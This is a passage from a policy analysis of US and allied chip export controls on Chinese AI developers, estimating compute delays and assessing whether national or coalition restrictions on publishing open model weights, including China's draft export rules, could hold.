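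Moonshot is more exposed because it rents most of its training compute and prefers foreign providers. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the time between major releases could grow from six months to 12 or more if Moonshot lost all foreign compute, and that Chinese data centres could not make up the shortfall. The same person expected Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027, about six months later than Moonshot's usual schedule implies. Moonshot has tried to rent more chips in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on theirs.

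These are forecasts from unnamed people, made before BIS had decided on the licences. They also depend on a complete cutoff, which is the worst case for Moonshot.

### Idle chips in Asia

Reports of unused capacity suggest that the rule changed who was renting chips. Ronit Jain of the compute exchange Liquid Compute says that Asian providers with Chinese customers have spare chips and are trying to rent them to American buyers (*Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times). Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* describes sellers offering thousands of B300s that they had apparently bought for Chinese tenants.

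Prices are weaker evidence. Liquid Compute's index of B300 rental prices fell 7 percent after the end of October, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. But the decline began earlier in October, before the rule, and the index was still 58 percent higher than a year before. Jain's company earns money by matching buyers with spare capacity, so he also has a reason to publicise a surplus.

Expected supply also fell. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia told server makers to stop shipping to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. Banks stopped issuing credit to Aolani, a Singaporean company that had agreed to provide compute to ByteDance, putting about $500 million of financing at risk. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) calls the shipment halt temporary.

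If chips in Johor sit idle, a Chinese developer has not necessarily lost compute, because it may have moved its work to Europe or to a data centre in Virginia. But if American companies rent the idle chips, the compute gap between the two countries widens because Chinese developers lose capacity and American companies gain it.

### How many months the rule could add

ChinaTalk modelled how long the rule would delay China's frontier compute from reaching a given level. By the end of 2028, each 10 percent of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay, so the headline figure of six months corresponds to stopping roughly half. Uncertainty about that share accounts for about half the spread in the results.

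The delay in capability is probably shorter than this delay in compute. Losing a third of the compute usable for frontier training would make the gap 1.5 times as large. If Chinese compute still tripled each year and the compute needed for a given capability still fell by two-thirds each year, closing the gap would take about two months longer. If the loss also slowed the growth of Chinese compute to twofold a year, a gap that was tenfold before the loss would take 18 months to close instead of 13.

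### What developers say about compute

Chinese developers have called chips their main constraint. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could put enormous compute into research while his team used most of its compute to meet customers' demands. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 percent or less. DeepSeek's V3.2 report attributed the model's narrower knowledge to limited training compute.

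Chinese companies that report a chip shortage might exaggerate it, since a shortage excuses a weak model and supports the case for loosening controls. But a company looking for investors also has reasons to hide one. American sources have conflicts of interest too. Huang, whose company sells the chips, argued that selling more of them to China would benefit the United States. Anthropic and OpenAI gain if governments restrict their Chinese competitors.

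Companies' actions are better evidence. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for more than a million H200s, and Moonshot had a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which it reportedly scrapped after the rule. They would not have gone to such trouble if domestic chips worked as well for them.

### The case that controls backfire

Critics argue that controls push Chinese buyers to domestic chips and reward efficient design. Hindustan Times' August 2025 opinion article *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy* uses Z.ai as its main example. The American government put the company on its trade blacklist in January 2025, and about six months later Z.ai released GLM-4.5, a strong and very cheap open model. The article says that Z.ai "runs on only eight Nvidia H20 chips", but Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements* makes clear that this is the number a user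 needs to run the finished model. Training it took far more.

Part of this argument has better evidence. Silicon UK describes an alliance of Chinese model developers and chipmakers formed in 2025, including Huawei, Biren and Moore Threads. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Z.ai and DeepSeek are building systems with Huawei. Each developer that adapts its software to Huawei's chips makes them more useful to the next developer. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks China could become less vulnerable to foreign controls over time.

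For now, though, more buyers can do little to raise Huawei's output, because HBM supply limits it. The table shows how long Huawei would take to replace the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent, if its production stayed at the 2026 level and all its new chips went toward replacing them.

| Huawei chips used as replacements | H100-equivalents made in 2026 | Time to replace the rented chips |
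|---|---|---|
| All | 880,000 | 16 months |
| Only those with HBM | 490,000 | 2.4 years |
| Only those with Chinese HBM | 120,000 | 10 years |

Huawei's chips also lose more of their rated speed in training than Nvidia's do, so the true times would be longer. Higher prices and guaranteed customers may still help Chinese memory makers expand, and the effect would show up mainly after 2028. Nobody can observe how much the Chinese government would have spent on domestic chips without American controls.

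The efficiency argument has a similar weakness. Chip scarcity probably encouraged DeepSeek to get more out of the H800, but it also limits experiments, and American developers can copy the methods DeepSeek publishes.

### Exclusion, delay or higher cost

Chinese developers kept improving their models after the controls began, so the controls did not exclude China from training large models. Four years after the first controls, Moonshot and Z.ai were publishing models that trailed the best American ones by months. Even without the rented chips, China has enough compute for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so it could still publish weights that exceed a fixed limit on capability.

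The controls have certainly raised costs, through fees, middlemen, slower chips and the work of adapting software. They have probably also caused delay, because money alone could not replace what Moonshot stood to lose, but the length of that delay is uncertain. It should be easier to estimate from the effects of the 2026 rule once BIS has ruled on the licences and Moonshot has either released K4 or failed to. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

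The United States could exclude other countries more easily. Shipments to four South-East Asian countries stopped within days of the rule, and none of them has a domestic chipmaker like Huawei. A developer in Thailand or Indonesia that wanted to build a much larger cluster would need American permission.

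## Laws and negotiations: whether one country or a small group can make a restriction hold

Chip controls have probably delayed Chinese developers, but no government has yet used them to stop anyone from publishing weights. The nearest precedent is the AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 US rule that limited both chips and weights.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes how the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies in the first tier, including France, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, could buy advanced chips with few limits. Most countries, including India, Switzerland, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, were in the second tier and faced caps on how many chips they could buy. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were in the third tier, where officials would normally refuse a licence.

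The last column shows how long a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take if all the chips worked as one cluster at 40 percent of their rated speed.

| Route for second-tier buyers | Cap (H100-equivalents) | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Small purchases without a licence | 1,699 | 4.7 years |
| Total for one country through 2027 | 49,901 | 59 days |
| Company with special approval, by the end of 2027 | about 320,000 | 9 days |

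The rule aimed to keep second-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which it set at 10²⁶ FLOP. Its caps were too loose to stop a run of that size, since a country could complete one in two months by putting its whole allocation into a single cluster. They would have done more to keep these countries behind as the frontier advanced, because the country cap was fixed through 2027 while the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year.

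The framework also created an export category for model weights, ECCN 4E091. Exporters would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The requirement would also have applied to foreign developers that trained such a model on chips under American control. Published weights were exempt, and CSIS points out that this gave second-tier countries a reason to favour open models. A developer that needed American permission to share its weights with a foreign partner could avoid the requirement by publishing them.

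The American government rescinded the framework in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect, so nobody knows how many countries would have complied. To turn it into a restriction on publishing weights, the government would have had to remove the exemption for published weights and make a country's access to chips depend on whether its developers published. Under the 2025 tiers, France could have bought almost unlimited chips regardless of whether Mistral published its weights.

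The American government can act much faster against its own developers. In June 2026 it issued a licence order that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) dates the order to 12 June. The Commerce Department had revoked it by early July, according to a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government.

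### The United States alone

If only the United States restricted weights, every other capable country would be a holdout, most importantly China. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, took first place from Claude Fable 5 on a front-end coding leaderboard within a day. K3 did much worse in government tests of cyber capabilities, but few users need the best model in every field.

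The measured lags suggest that an American restriction at a given capability level would hold for about three to nine months. Since the leading American developers already keep their best weights private, a new law would mainly affect American companies that publish weaker models.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that penalising open weights in the United States would give other countries the lead in open models. R Street's *Model Panic* examines whether limiting access to one company's model controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. Its test case is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and which found hundreds of flaws in Firefox. The paper concludes that the limits did not hold for long. By October, GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, though that isn't the same as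 finding unknown flaws.

A delay of a few months can still help if people use it to prepare. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which could look for weaknesses in their own software before attackers had a comparable model. The same delay would be much less useful against a model that helped people make pathogens.

### Adding the countries that make the chips

Khawam argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. Evidence on chip production suggests that finished chips and rented clusters are the most important chokepoints for the next year or two, because a developer needs them before it can train anything. It also suggests that high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines matter over several years, because they limit how many chips China can make for itself. Access to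 closed models matters too, because a holdout can use it for distillation.

The United States can block most sales of finished chips alone, but it needs allies to control the rest. If the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (which makes other essential chipmaking equipment) joined it, the coalition could deny chips, memory and machines to any country that did not restrict its developers' weights.

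China would still be the strongest holdout. Its measured lag of three to nine months is a starting point for estimating how much longer the restriction would hold. If each year China's compute triples and the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds, that lag equals a gap in effective compute of about 1.7 to 5.2 times. Rented chips make up about a third of China's compute in clusters large enough for frontier training. Losing all of them would make the gap 1.5 times as large, and losing access to foreign memory and machines would also slow the growth of China's compute.

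| China's frontier compute after a cutoff | Time for Chinese weights to catch up |
|---|---|
| No loss, triples each year | 3 to 9 months |
| Loses a third, then grows 1.5-fold each year | 8 to 16 months |
| Loses a third, then stops growing | 10 to 22 months |

These growth rates are assumptions, and the last row is unlikely because Huawei would keep making chips. The table also assumes that distillation keeps working as well as it does now. Stronger defences against it would lengthen every estimate. Even so, the coalition might roughly double how long an American restriction binds. It could not keep China below a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, because the Ascend chips that Huawei makes in 2026 with Chinese memory could complete a training run of that size in about one to two months.

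The coalition would have much more power over countries that cannot make AI chips. A developer in Indonesia or Brazil could not build a large new cluster without the coalition's permission. France is a harder case, because Mistral could keep training on the chips it already has. The Dutch government would also have to help cut off a fellow member of the European Union, and the Dutch company ASML is one of Mistral's investors.

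The allies already cooperate on export controls for chipmaking equipment. Japan tightened its controls in August 2026, according to the Shenzhen bulletin, and a later issue lists the equipment as a focus of American coordination with allies. These measures all concern what China can buy. A restriction on model weights would require more from the allies, because South Korea, for example, would have to stop its own companies from publishing powerful models.

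### The United States and China together

An agreement between the two largest producers would remove the strongest holdout, probably leaving France as the next strongest. Mistral Large 4 took an estimated 1.1 to 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a ninetieth to a forty-fifth of the 10²⁷ assumed for the largest runs of 2026. If each year Mistral's compute tripled and the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds, Mistral would match the capability of those runs in 21 to 25 months. If distillation and other shortcuts also narrowed the gap fourfold, about as much as they seem to for Chinese developers, it would take 13 to 17 months.

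A restriction by the United States and China might therefore hold for one to two years without French cooperation. If the United States also refused to sell Mistral more chips and Mistral's training cluster stopped growing, the same calculation gives roughly two to four years. Mistral could shorten that considerably by using the 18,000 chips in its cloud service for training instead of for customers. After France, the countries most likely to hold out are South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, which have trained much smaller models but plan very large data centres.

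These estimates apply only to capabilities beyond those of the best weights already online. They also depend on whether China would agree to keep weights private, and it showed little sign of doing so until mid-2026. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that the Chinese government can stop companies from releasing weights, by law or otherwise. He infers that it did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change its mind, but doubts that fear of dissidents will, because the government already watches the domestic internet closely.

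In July, China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, and the options went as far as barring public release, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026). Nine days later, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source, and he also called for AI to remain secure and controllable.

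### What China's draft rules would control

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of the 23 that concern AI, the draft would ban the export of six and require a licence for 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm.

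The proposed bans cover technology for AI-assisted cyberattacks and for generating malicious code, agents for sensitive uses such as defence and core government work, and models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category of data. Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, would need a licence. The draft makes exceptions for important data that anyone can lawfully obtain, and for models in which it makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data, if the developer meets several safety conditions. A model could therefore come under the rules because of its training data even if that data never left China.

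For large models in general, ChinaTalk (2026) reports that the draft would require a licence to export the core technology, including weights, source code and training methods. A model needs to meet only one of three tests:

| Test | Threshold | Released Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | at least 10²⁶ FLOP | none known |
| Size | at least 2 trillion parameters | four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max |
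| "Global leading" capability | top ten in the world | depends on the ranking |

The compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is the same as in the American framework, but the parameter threshold would have more effect at first. Chinese developers often build mixture-of-experts models, which can be very large and still take far less compute than that to train. The largest Chinese runs that ChinaTalk cites took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers could avoid the parameter threshold by staying just under 2 trillion, but some plan larger models. Alibaba, for example, plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

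The third test is the vaguest, but unlike the other two, it would adjust as frontier models improve. Officials could use rankings of overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft does not specify whose rankings count. A model with only average overall performance could qualify because many people used it.

### Whether publishing weights would count as an export

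China's draft export rules exclude technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so they would not cover weights that a Chinese developer has already published. For new releases, a ministry spokesperson said that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, which would let an export go ahead as soon as the company reported it (Global Times, *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). The ministry thus seems to treat publication as a kind of export that it would normally approve at once.

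Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would count as an export, but selling access to it over the internet would not, according to the spokesperson's remarks in Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. A company might therefore have to seek permission to give its weights to one foreign customer but receive it automatically to give them to everybody, an oddity the American framework shared.

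The draft rules do not restrict model weights, but CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), sees them as a sign of a potential shift in China's longtime embrace of open-weight models. The draft would give officials a list of powerful models and a licensing system. Officials could later use these to review releases individually instead of approving them automatically, without having to design a new system.

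Since 16 October, part of the system has required companies to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use or let a foreign owner take control of it. ChinaTalk connects the rule on foreign control with Manus, a Chinese startup that moved to Singapore and agreed to a sale to Meta before Chinese regulators had the sale reversed. A laboratory that tried to move abroad to avoid a Chinese restriction on weights would face the same obstacle.

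The public comment period ended on 15 November. Two days later, Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the bans and licences as proposals, with only the registration requirement in force. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to release large models before the rules are final. Announcing a restriction early can therefore cause some of the releases it is meant to prevent.

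### What Chinese developers changed

Some Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November 2026 that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber capabilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The timing suggests the draft rules had some influence, but these companies had other reasons. Alibaba sells cloud computing and may earn more from a model that customers can use only through its own service. Hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to the security company CrowdStrike, and publicity like that can put off business customers. Z.ai had begun its precautions before the announcement. It reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights in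 August.

Instead of withholding the weights, a developer can leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data and release a model that is less useful for an attack. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that this is a good compromise but not a complete solution. Anyone with the weights and suitable data can train some of the missing skills back in. Much of what makes a model good at ordinary programming also helps it attack software, so a developer can remove only part of the danger without making the product worse.

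### What an agreement would need

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). These give officials a way to talk about an accident or a dangerous release, but neither government has promised to restrict weights.

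An agreement not to publish model weights would be easier to check than an agreement not to train models. If a Chinese company put a powerful model's weights online, American researchers could download and test them the same day, without inspectors having to enter any data centre. Deliberate leaks would be harder to deal with, because a government could let weights leak and blame thieves.

The two governments may also want different things. Anthropic argues in its position on open-weight models that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military. An agreement to restrict the publication of weights would not prevent that. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and benefits from controls on them, but its distinction between published and secret models is sound. Restricting publication keeps capabilities from criminals and small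 groups, whom both governments have reason to fear, but does not settle the military rivalry between the two countries.

That rivalry also makes chips hard to use as a bargaining tool. An offer of chips can persuade China to join only if the United States is willing to sell them once China agrees. American policy has instead tried to keep China behind regardless of what Chinese developers publish. A Chinese official who expects the controls to continue has little reason to give up open weights, which win Chinese companies users abroad and put pressure on American companies' prices. China might still restrict weights to protect itself from cyberattacks or to keep valuable technology at home, and its draft rules mention both concerns. A restriction that China adopts for its own reasons would probably last longer than one it accepts in exchange for chips.

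### Objections to using chips as leverage

Even a perfect agreement would come too late for models whose weights are already public, such as Kimi K3, because anyone who has the weights can keep them and train them further. A restriction could still cover capabilities that no open model has yet. But if such a capability stays dangerous indefinitely, the restriction would have to hold indefinitely, because a single open release of a model with that capability would end the protection.

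The leverage gained from withholding chips will also weaken as China produces more of its own. Under Epoch AI's generous projection, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If it exported 1 percent of them to one country, that country could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in less than a month. Holdouts other than China could then build a cluster without American chips. Huawei has no such surplus now, and the projections for 2028 are far lower, so the United States and its allies can probably still influence countries outside China for a few years by threatening to withhold chips. They could use that time to negotiate an agreement that does not depend on the threat.

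Another objection is that refusing chips encourages countries to find substitutes. China is already doing so, and further controls may change its plans only slightly, so the risk may be greater elsewhere. CSIS warned that second-tier countries could respond to the Diffusion Framework with a "Third Way", building a less advanced set of AI technologies together to depend less on the United States. Malaysia had strong reasons to object to the framework, since its data centres were on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. The terms of supply could reduce this risk, because a country that can buy all the chips it wants if it restricts weights has less reason to build its own industry than one that faces a cap whatever it does.

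The objection about power is harder to answer, because a successful restriction would leave a few governments and companies in control of the most capable models, and everyone else would depend on them for access. CSIS points out that telling a country it was never likely to compete is very different from forbidding it to try. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose their method, 23 build at least partly on existing open weights. A restriction would leave those projects with ageing models, giving their governments good reason to oppose it.

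Open weights do not make these countries fully independent either. *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, argues that a Europe relying on Chinese open weights would only exchange one dependency for another. But relying on open weights is less risky. A European company that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it even if Moonshot never publishes another model, while customers of Claude Mythos 5 lost access after a single order from the American government.

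Countries that join a restriction could offer other countries guaranteed access to closed models, perhaps on local servers, and a vote on where to set the capability limit. The June order makes such a guarantee hard to believe, because the American government cut off allies as well as rivals. A credible offer would probably have to include something the United States could not withdraw overnight, such as chips that the other country already owns or a copy of the weights in its government's custody. Each copy would add another government that could leak or publish the weights.
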